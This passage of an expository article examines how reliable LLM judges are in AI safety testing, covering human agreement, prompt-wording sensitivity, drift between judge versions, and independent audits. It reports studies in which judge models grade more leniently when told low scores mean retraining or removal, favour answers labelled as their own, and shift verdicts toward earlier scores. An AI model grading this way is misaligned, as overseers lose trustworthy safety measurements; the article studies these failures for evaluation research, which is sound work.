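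Other studies compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) tested an attack that weakens a model's refusals through extra training. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with one human grader on 82.3% of 288 answers and with the other on 81.2%, while the two graders agreed with each other on 76.0%.

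A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if it makes fewer random mistakes. If everyone's mistakes were independent, these figures would mean that each person was wrong about 14% of the time and the judge about 6%. Any mistakes they share would make all of them look more accurate than they are.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the judge flags too many answers or too few. Half of the 288 answers were labeled harmful, apparently by the judge. The judge and the first human rater disagreed on 51 answers. If the judge had flagged all 51, that rater confirmed only 65% of its flags, and the attack's measured success was far too high. If the judge had flagged none of them, all of its flags were correct and it missed some harmful answers. The published agreement figures fit either case.

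In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges and three people score 80 samples from reasoning models on 20 safety principles. For labels of unsafe content, kappa between judges and people was 0.71 on the models' reasoning and 0.74 on their final answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between people. Each grader gave 1,600 scores, but on only 80 samples, so the check was smaller than it sounds. In both this study and the one on extra training, the researchers who checked the judge were also using it to evaluate their own method.

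These results contradict the coin-flip study less than they seem to. The extra-training study included answers that were easy to recognize as safe, while Schwinn and colleagues mostly left such answers out. It also used a newer judge and an attack that needs no garbled text in the prompt. A judge may do well on fluent answers and refusals but poorly on the strange text that some attacks produce.

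Some judges also refuse to grade. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several ways of scoring attacks and, where possible, used a model without safety training as the judge, because an ordinary model might refuse to process the harmful text. Those refusals would have added errors unrelated to the scoring method.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A developer also has to write instructions for the judge, and small changes in wording can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Half told the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and half asked for one overall decision. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 sets to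 judge six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests.

The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt. Most of this variation came from wording that should have made no difference. Among prompts with instructions to check each claim, one that described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" produced a rate of 15.3%, while one that described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced 33.3%.

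The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.89 between pairs of instruction sets. Six models form 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions disagreed on average about the order of less than one pair. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions. Models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often changed places.

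A stable ranking doesn't help a developer whose model has to meet a fixed limit. With a limit of 5%, the wording would decide whether three of the six models passed:

| Model graded | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Instructions giving a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 1 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 2 of 12 |
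| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Most of the swing came from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. People might also disagree about whether paraphrasing a song lyric is harmful. For chemical and biological weapons, the swing was 4.3 points, which is large relative to an average rate of 5.5%.

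Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions were most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models it graded. When Zhang spread the instructions over three judges, the average tau fell to 0.74, which means about two pairs of models were ranked in a different order.

### Judges that disagree with one another

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of material, one containing advice and decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and the other containing requests about violence, crime and similar topics. When the judges decided whether an English answer was safe, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.60 for the violent and criminal topics but −0.04 for the regulated advice, which is no better than chance.

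One judge with a different rule could account for most of the disagreement, so the second figure doesn't mean that all six judges were guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while most of the others usually labeled it safe. If five judges labeled every answer safe and the sixth labeled four fifths of them unsafe, any two judges would agree 73% of the time on average, close to the actual figure of 74%. One psychiatrist's view of chatbot disclaimers had a similar effect among the human graders that Jafari and colleagues studied.

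The judges may have agreed more on violence partly because most of those answers were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to recognize. Individual judges were also sometimes inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The study had no human labels to show which judge was right.

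The Judge Reliability Harness, a free software tool from the research organization RAND, tests LLM judges by altering the answers they grade. It changes the spacing, paraphrases the text, makes it longer or shorter, or rewrites it so that the correct label flips. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that no judge was reliable on every benchmark.

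That conclusion rests on only 10 to 16 samples per test. In one test, the harness edited records of AI agents to make the agents break a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations and the other three judges caught 14 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On HarmBench, the judges averaged between 50% and 62% when only the spacing had changed, but they averaged only 68% on exact copies, so it is hard to tell how much the spacing mattered. The tool is more useful than these first results because a developer can run it on thousands of its own saved answers.

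Good agreement between judges wouldn't show that their scores are accurate either. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave customer-service calls similar scores on most measures. Yet on one safety measure for telecom calls, a human grader's average score was three to six times as high as either judge's, a difference that a developer would have missed by checking one judge against the other. The study, by employees of the software company Sprinklr, compares only averages, so it can't show which calls caused the difference.

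### Who gains from a high or low score

Researchers who propose a new attack benefit from a high success rate because it makes the attack look important, so they have little reason to look for false positives. A developer about to release a model benefits when the judge misses harm. Companies that sell safeguards may gain customers when models look dangerous. The same judge's errors could therefore favor one group in one study and another group in the next.

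A developer can get a lower score without dishonestly changing any labels, by trying several sets of instructions and deciding that the one with the lowest rate is the most sensible. In Zhang's study, that would have cut Kimi K2.5's rate from as much as 17.7% to 3.9%.

Rereading only the answers the judge flagged has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a model fails a 5% limit because the judge flags 27 of its 500 answers. The team rereads the 27, correctly decides that three are harmless, and reports 4.8%, without rereading the other 473. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80, the 24 harmful answers it caught suggest that there are about 30 in total, and the true rate is about 6%. Even when every correction is right, rereading only flagged answers can never raise the reported rate. A team whose model had initially scored 4.8% would probably not have reread anything.

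No published study seems to have had a developer's graders and independent graders label the same answers, so the size of any bias toward the developer's own model is unknown. The comparison would be inexpensive. Suppose the independent graders alone call 3% of all answers harmful, and the developer's graders alone call another 1% harmful. About 800 saved answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the independent graders didn't know the developer's labels. The study could also include answers from a competitor's model, to tell self-interest from an honest difference in standards. Self-interest should make the developer's graders more lenient toward their own model, while a different standard should affect both models about equally.

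### Outside auditors

Outside audits could provide this kind of check, and two sets of rules in the United States now call for them. Under a White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

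The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for missing the date.

Illinois has gone further by legally requiring annual audits by independent third parties (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

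Those audits cover developers' safety practices, which may not include the labels themselves. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests, used its approved judge and applied its own limit without reading any of the answers. This would catch a company that skipped a test, but not a judge that missed a quarter of the harmful answers. To catch such a judge, the auditor would have to draw a random sample of the saved answers, including those the judge labeled safe, and have people label them again.

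An auditor that a developer chooses and pays also has a reason not to upset its client, who can hire someone else next year. But it has a reason to be strict too, since a lenient audit could badly damage its reputation after an accident. Outsiders need to be able to check the results, as with the psychiatric studies by companies that sold central rating. They can check an AI audit only if the auditor publishes its error rates or shares the labeled sample.

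Government graders would not depend on developers for fees, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal AI safety center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, recently had to start reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The White House has its own accord with the developers and may not be neutral about how well their models do, though the article doesn't show that anyone has changed a score.

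## LLM judges told about consequences, earlier scores or authorship

An LLM judge's prompt can contain the kind of information that biases human raters, such as who wrote an answer or what will happen after a bad score, even though the judge doesn't need to recruit patients or keep clients. Researchers can measure the effect by giving a judge the same saved answer twice and changing only that information. Medical comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors seldom isolate the effect this well, because the two assessors are different people and often see different things.

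Many judges changed their scores in these experiments, though not always in the same direction. Some of the cues that changed older judges' scores barely affect judges released in 2026. Most of the experiments measured judgments of quality, not harm, so applying the results to safety tests involves some guesswork.

### When a low score means retraining

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become lenient when told what their verdicts will lead to. The researchers collected 1,520 answers to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. Some answers were safe and helpful, some were refusals, some were clearly harmful, and some were ambiguous, such as one that accurately described how household chemicals react but left out the safety advice.

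Three judges labeled each answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, making 18,240 judgments in total. One set was neutral. The other three added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

The largest drop on the safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1-32B. It labeled 33.1% of the ambiguous HarmBench answers unsafe under neutral instructions, but 23.3% when high scores would lead to wider release. That 9.8-point drop is the largest of 72 results, so luck probably contributed to it. Averaging the published results over the three judges and three messages gives smaller changes:

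| Kind of answer | Change in share labeled unsafe, HarmBench | Change in share labeled unsafe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | −2.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Refusal | −0.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Ambiguous | −5.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Clearly harmful | −2.2 points | −0.8 points |

A six-point drop in the share of ambiguous answers a judge flags could still decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model gives 500 answers, of which 10 are clearly harmful and 50 are ambiguous. If the judge flags all 10 harmful answers and 17 of the ambiguous ones, the harm rate is 5.4%. If it flags only 14 of the ambiguous ones, the rate is 4.8%, and the model meets a 5% limit.

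Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 results as lenient and calculate that this many would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Their tables show 56, including 10 in which the rate didn't change. The rate fell in 46 results and rose in 16. That split would still be very unlikely if the results were independent coin tosses, but they aren't, because all three messages are compared with the same neutral round. A judge that happened to be strict in that round would look lenient under all three messages. The results also differ by benchmark. The rate fell in 30 results and rose in 3 on HarmBench, but fell in 16 and rose in 13 on WildGuard.

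Leniency can also reduce errors. Of the 46 drops, 21 were on safe answers or refusals, where flagging less means fewer false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers under neutral instructions and 7.3% under each of the other three. The ambiguous answers have no human labels, so it's unclear how many a good judge should flag. The clearest evidence that leniency made judging worse is the two-point drop on clearly harmful HarmBench answers.

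The experiment also needed a control message that didn't mention consequences, because any extra text might change a judge's verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding version numbers and review committee notes to a safety policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Most of those changes were from safe to unsafe, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. So extra text probably doesn't always make judges more lenient, but the two experiments used different judges and put the text in different places.

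DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for references to the consequences the judge had been told about and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people can't detect the bias by checking a judge's reasoning. Finding none is suspicious, because the search terms included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which should turn up by accident now and then in reasoning about drugs, weapons and crime. The search may not have worked as described, and someone could have checked whether it did by reading a sample of the reasoning.

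### A low score from an earlier attempt

A site rater in a drug trial usually knows which visit it is and how the patient scored last time, and may be reluctant to give a different score. An LLM judge is in a similar position if its prompt includes an earlier score.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the minimum for acceptance. Some prompts gave the judge only the task, the text and the rubric. Others also described the text as a revision and included its attempt number and a supposed earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. Of the 192,000 evaluations they attempted, 185,271 produced a usable score.

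Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22.29 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14.40 percentage points. Two of the Llama models hardly changed. The judges made thousands of evaluations but of only 20 texts, which limits how far the results generalize. The researchers had also chosen texts of middling quality, many of them close to the cutoff, where a small change in score can reverse a decision.

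Lowering the score was defensible, because the prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, and a sensible rater might treat a colleague's low opinion as weak evidence that something is wrong. But a developer usually wants a second score as a check on the first, and it is less useful for that if the second judge leans toward the first one's answer.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score. They tested this on one summary, where seeing the score lowered the model's rating by 0.43 points with ordinary instructions and by 0.46 when it was told to ignore the score. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

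The warning worked better on labels. The researchers, who work for the messaging company Infobip, took 441 marketing messages that people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labeled all 441 again, either without any earlier label or with a wrong one in its prompt. The table shows how many it got right:

| Instructions | 222 messages the older model got wrong: no label shown → wrong label shown | 219 messages it got right: no label shown → wrong label shown | Total lost |
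|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48 → 25 | 167 → 150 | 40 |
| Reason step by step | 82 → 50 | 149 → 137 | 44 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 66 → 50 | 163 → 163 | 16 |

With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many of the older model's mistakes when it could see that model's labels. The warning prevented any net loss on the second group but not on the first. This test overstates the harm of showing earlier labels, because every label shown was wrong. The older model was right about half the time, and showing its correct labels would presumably have helped.

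No judge in either experiment saw a high earlier score. Seeing one is the more worrying case for a safety test, because a developer's previous model version has usually passed. A judge that knows this might grade the new version more leniently, but these results don't show whether it would.

### What other people thought of the answer

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) makes an explicit comparison with the blinding of assessors in clinical trials. The researchers asked a model a factual question, showed it the opinions of six named people, and asked it again. Six judges then rated the final answer twice, once on its own and once alongside the six opinions.

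On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern. Averaging the six judges' ratings could therefore hide most of the effect.

The reverse pattern may be partly reasonable. An answer with a small error looks worse beside six correct ones, and a correct answer looks more impressive after six people have argued for a mistake. Guerra and colleagues measured only whether ratings rose or fell, not whether the judges sided with the six people, so the results don't show whether the opinions misled the judges or gave them useful information.

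### Whose answer it is

Early work on authorship used the names of real models. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title, with no author's name, the true names or false names. Claude and Gemini chose their own posts this often:

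| Judge | No names | True names | False name on the judge's own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60% | 18.5% (named as Gemini's) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (named as Claude's) |

The name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed much less than votes did, by 12 points at most. With only ten titles, the exact percentages mean little. Using real names also makes it hard to tell whether a judge favors its own work or the model with the better reputation.

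In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these effects and also removed differences in writing style. They had each of ten recent models pick 20 story ingredients from a pre-written list of 200, and do this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them.

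After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, judges rated their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher than the others. This average leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Before the adjustment, some judges seemed to favor their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

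With all ten judges included, the same calculation gives a self-preference of 0.18 points. A further analysis, which let self-preference differ from judge to judge, found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges varied by around half a point. A developer that relies on one judge needs results for that judge, because the judge could still favor or penalize its own work.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was its own or that it came from another language model, whether or not this was true. Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when they were told the selections were their own. All ten judges did this, and the true author made almost no difference. In a repeat with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. Subtracting a fixed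 amount from every score therefore wouldn't correct for the label, because it can raise scores on some parts of a rubric and lower them on others.

This matters to developers who use their own model to judge itself or its successor. Asking a model to review its own answer automatically labels the answer as the model's own.

### How judges from 2026 compare

The best evidence on current judges comes from Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They gave judges pairs of answers, one better than the other, then altered the prompt to see whether the verdict flipped. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the flips that occurred without any alteration.

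*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a judge with nothing changed altered 21.2% of its results on individual prompts. The two models it compared were closely matched, which makes such flips more likely, and most flips canceled out, so the overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. But a researcher who adds a label and counts the flips needs to subtract the number that occur in a plain rerun, or could mistake all of them for bias.

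The table gives the number of verdicts per 100 that changed beyond those that changed on a rerun. The 2026 judges were two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change | Five judges from 2026 | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Famous model's name on the worse answer, weaker model's name on the better one | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 3 |
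| Answers in the opposite order | 1 to 6 | 21 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 to 19 | 4 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 26 to 35 | 14 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 29 to 38 | 30 |

Names, majorities and order hardly affect the newer judges. However, the instructions told every judge to ignore the order of the answers and the names of the assistants, so Lukassen and colleagues tested only judges that had been warned. They also didn't test the effects of earlier scores or consequences, or whether a judge favors its own work.

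The small effect of names is compatible with the larger effect of the words "your own" in the study by Chae and colleagues. A judge choosing between a better and a worse answer will often make the same choice even if a name slightly shifts its assessment. Chae and colleagues instead asked for ratings of story ingredients, which have no correct score, so a slight shift could show up directly in the ratings.

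The newer judges react strongly to tone and citations, which are part of the answer itself. Some of those reactions may be right, because the citations were fake and a judge should mark an answer down for a fake citation. Rewriting a clear answer in a sad or angry tone may also make it less clear. Still, a typical 2026 judge picked the better answer 97% of the time before it was rewritten in an emotional tone and 30% of the time afterward, which seems too large a drop for a loss of clarity alone to explain.

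Cheaper judges may need more protection from information that could sway their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, at about a thirty-seventh of the cost. When two of these models, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, were told that a majority held a particular view, they changed 26 and 27 of every 100 verdicts, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

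None of the experiments on names and labels had judges decide whether an answer was harmful. A developer could easily test whether names affect those decisions by giving its judge the same saved answers under its own model's name, under a competitor's name and with no name. If seeing the developer's model's name changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 2% of all answers, and from harmless to harmful on 1%, a test with about 2,400 answers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

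### Hiding what the judge doesn't need

Removing information is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it, and for an LLM judge it costs almost nothing. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models forget during later training, describes a judge that never learns which model it is grading, how that model was trained or what its total score is. For a safety test, a reasonable division would be:

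| Information | In the judge's prompt? |
|---|---|
| Name, version and developer of the model | No |
| Earlier scores, attempt number, other judges' labels | No |
| Release limit, running total, consequences of the result | No |
| Version numbers and committee notes in the safety policy | No |
| The user's request and earlier turns of the conversation | Yes |
| What an AI agent did and what it had permission to do | Yes |
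| Verified facts needed to check the answer | Yes, the same for every model |

Someone still has to know which answer came from which model. *SGHA* (2026) used five LLM judges to compare methods of finding research problems. The researchers collected every output before judging began, hid the names of the methods, and used the key matching outputs to methods only after scoring. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a public ledger that locks in the judge's scores before anyone reveals which model wrote each answer. An outside auditor could then confirm that the scores came first without relying on the developer's word.

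Judges can also learn a model's name from the files they inspect. In Brueckner, Patel and colleagues' *K-Bench* (2026), three judges that weren't told the models' identities scored 1,602 runs by AI agents and opened the files each run left behind. A model's name could appear in a file, a folder name or an error message, and the price of a run could also reveal it. Developers need to find and replace these details before judging. Blinding doesn't make judges agree, however. Two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, but the combined scores ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first.

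An LLM judge can be blinded in a way that no human rater can, because it can grade each answer with no memory of earlier ones. A central rater who doesn't know the visit number may still recognize a patient's voice or hear that she has finished her tablets. A person grading AI answers remembers previous ones, and in the experiments by Levari and colleagues that was enough to change people's standards. If the developer makes a fresh call for each answer, the judge gets no information about how many harmful answers came before, whether the previous version passed or when the release is due. The developer can also save the exact prompt, which records everything the judge was given.

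A developer can lose this advantage without noticing. Putting fifty answers in one prompt to save money lets the judge compare them, and a judge with web search or a memory of earlier conversations may find information the prompt left out. The people who choose the judge's instructions should also be blind, since they could otherwise pick the wording that gives the lowest rate of harm.

### Clues in the text itself

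Even without labels, a judge might recognize a model from its writing. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and score each other's answers without names, then compared those scores with ratings from trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict, and they also favored other models from the same developer.

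Some of this may not be favoritism. The human ratings were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers were better than those ratings showed, a competent judge would score them higher than the humans did, and the analysis would count the difference as bias. That could also explain why Llama 3 8B, one of the weaker models, seemed biased against its own answers. It doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than several of the others, still favored its own answers.

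A judge can also favor its own model's answers without recognizing them as its own. If the judge and the model being graded make the same error about a drug interaction, the judge will not penalize an answer that repeats it. Hiding the graded model's name does not prevent this, but a judge from another developer might catch the error.

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing model-specific formatting and style "where possible". Deleting a model's name or the kind of heading it uses most is fairly safe. Rewriting whole answers, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, is riskier in a safety test because the rewriting model might refuse, soften a threat or drop the quantity that made a recipe dangerous. A developer that tries it should have people label a sample of answers before and after the rewrite.

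It may be enough to measure how well the judge can identify which model wrote each answer. After scoring, the developer can ask the judge to guess in a separate call, much as one depression trial asked its raters to guess the treatment. Suppose that attributing an answer to itself makes the judge 4 percentage points less likely to flag it as harmful. If the judge attributes to itself 50% of its own model's answers and 20% of a competitor's, the comparison is off by 4 × (0.50 − 0.20), or 1.2 percentage points. If its guesses are no better than chance, style is unlikely to be causing favoritism.

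### Context the judge needs

Hiding everything except the answer would make some judgments worse. Guerra and colleagues also had judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, four judges gave right answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. Without some reference, few LLM judges or people can tell whether a chemical procedure would work, so hiding a chemist's notes from them would only add errors.

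Judges need even more context to grade AI agents, because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on who allowed it. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, but alarming if the instruction came from a web page. The judge's prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) therefore includes the user's request, the full record of what the agent did, and where each piece of information came from. It also includes the rule that a user's permission doesn't make an unsafe action safe.

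One way to decide what to tell the judge is to ask whether the information would change the correct label. A user's message saying he wants to hurt his neighbor would change it, but the name of the model that replied would not. Other agents' opinions are harder to classify because they may contain both useful facts and social pressure. For these, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer blind first and then again with the extra context. People could then read the answers whose ratings changed most.

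Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore context that matters. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were generally unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their assumptions. Such a judge might do very well in the experiments on names and consequences, because its verdicts would hardly change. A fair test should therefore include cases where the added information ought to change the label, such as a dosage question attributed first to a nurse and then to someone planning an overdose.

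## When the LLM judge is replaced by a new version

A human rater can drift without anyone intervening, as some of the Hamilton raters had when they were retested after 12 months. The labels from an LLM judge with fixed weights and instructions may vary a little between runs, but its standard changes only when someone changes the model, the instructions or the software that runs them. The change then happens all at once and affects every answer the judge scores afterward.

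In the tests so far, some new versions were stricter than the old ones, others were more lenient, and one barely distinguished good work from bad. Developers can catch most large changes by having each version score a fixed set of human-labeled items, although the set becomes less useful as it ages.

### A new judge or a new model

Suppose a developer's last model had a harmful-response rate of 4% and its new model has a rate of 6%, but the developer changed judges in between. The new model may be more harmful, or the new judge may be stricter. If the developer saved the old model's answers, it can have both judges score both sets:

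| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answers | 4% | 8% |
| New model's answers | 3% | 6% |

In this example, both judges rate the new model safer, and the apparent rise comes entirely from the change of judge. If the old judge is no longer available, the developer can still fill in every cell except the lower left, because it already has the old judge's labels for the old answers.

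Old judges do become unavailable. OpenAI retires its models on announced dates, after which its standard service stops accepting requests for them. Researchers have long used the Perspective API, run by Google's Jigsaw unit, to score how toxic a text is. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help in moving to a replacement.

Perspective, a scoring service, also changed without warning. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to rescore about 99,000 prompts from a public dataset. It rated 11,676 of them toxic in February 2023, down from 21,744 in 2020. The researchers also rescored saved text from the 37 language models on the HELM benchmark. Thirteen models' scores changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd. HELM had scored each model when it was added,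 so some models had ranked lower only because an earlier version of Perspective had scored them.

Perspective is a classifier, not an LLM judge, but LLM judges can also differ this much on harmful text. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same 190 answers and instructions. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the answers as fully complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% that way.

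### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three model families: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. They ran downloaded copies so that no provider could change a model during the study. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed.

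They describe a judge's score with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight each quality gets. The constant b is the judge's overall leniency, and g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can change b, w or g, and each change causes a different problem. For example, four proposals might get these scores:

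| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| New version, moved origin | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| New version, changed order | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| New version, lost resolution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If only the origin has moved, the user can recalibrate, in this case by subtracting one point from every new score. If the order has changed, no order-preserving conversion can turn the old scores into the new ones, so the user has to rescore the old work with the new version or keep using the old version. If the new version has lost resolution, its scores contain too little information to be corrected, and the user should not use that version.

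The harmful-response rate can stay the same even if the new judge ranks the answers in a different order. If the old judge flags 27 of 500 answers and the new judge flags a different 27, the rate is 5.4% both times.

The three families had different problems. The table leaves out the 48 proposals that Zhang and Yang set aside as anchors. Tau is Kendall's measure of agreement between rankings.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
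|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tau between old and new version | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tau when the old version scores twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Tau when the new version scores twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a shift in origin. The version change also replaced 37% of the items in Qwen's top 30%, but rerunning the same version replaced 24% to 29%, so much of that turnover is ordinary noise.

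Gemma's average score changed little, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. The order of the proposals also changed, which stretching the scale alone would not cause. The two versions' rankings agreed less with each other than either version's did with its own rerun. The new order may have been an improvement, since the new Gemma's scores matched the reviewers' views of soundness better than those of any other judge in the study.

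The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions restored part of the lost variation in scores. The same model's scores for computer code did not bunch together this way, so a judge that passes a check on one task may fail on another.

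The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is weaker evidence than the 93%. When nearly every proposal has the same score, the top 30% depends mostly on how the researchers break ties, and choosing at random would change 70% of the selection. In another comparison in the same paper, the turnover was about 34%. When the old Mistral scored the proposals twice, 38% of its selection changed.

Zhang and Yang also checked whether the two versions disagreed because they had different information. They gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal, which narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations. Placebo lists, which had general facts about the field but nothing about the proposal, narrowed it at least as much, so the small effect probably came from adding a list, not from the facts in it.

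None of this supports a general rule that newer judges are stricter, and they aren't always more accurate either. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model.

### Checking a new version before using it

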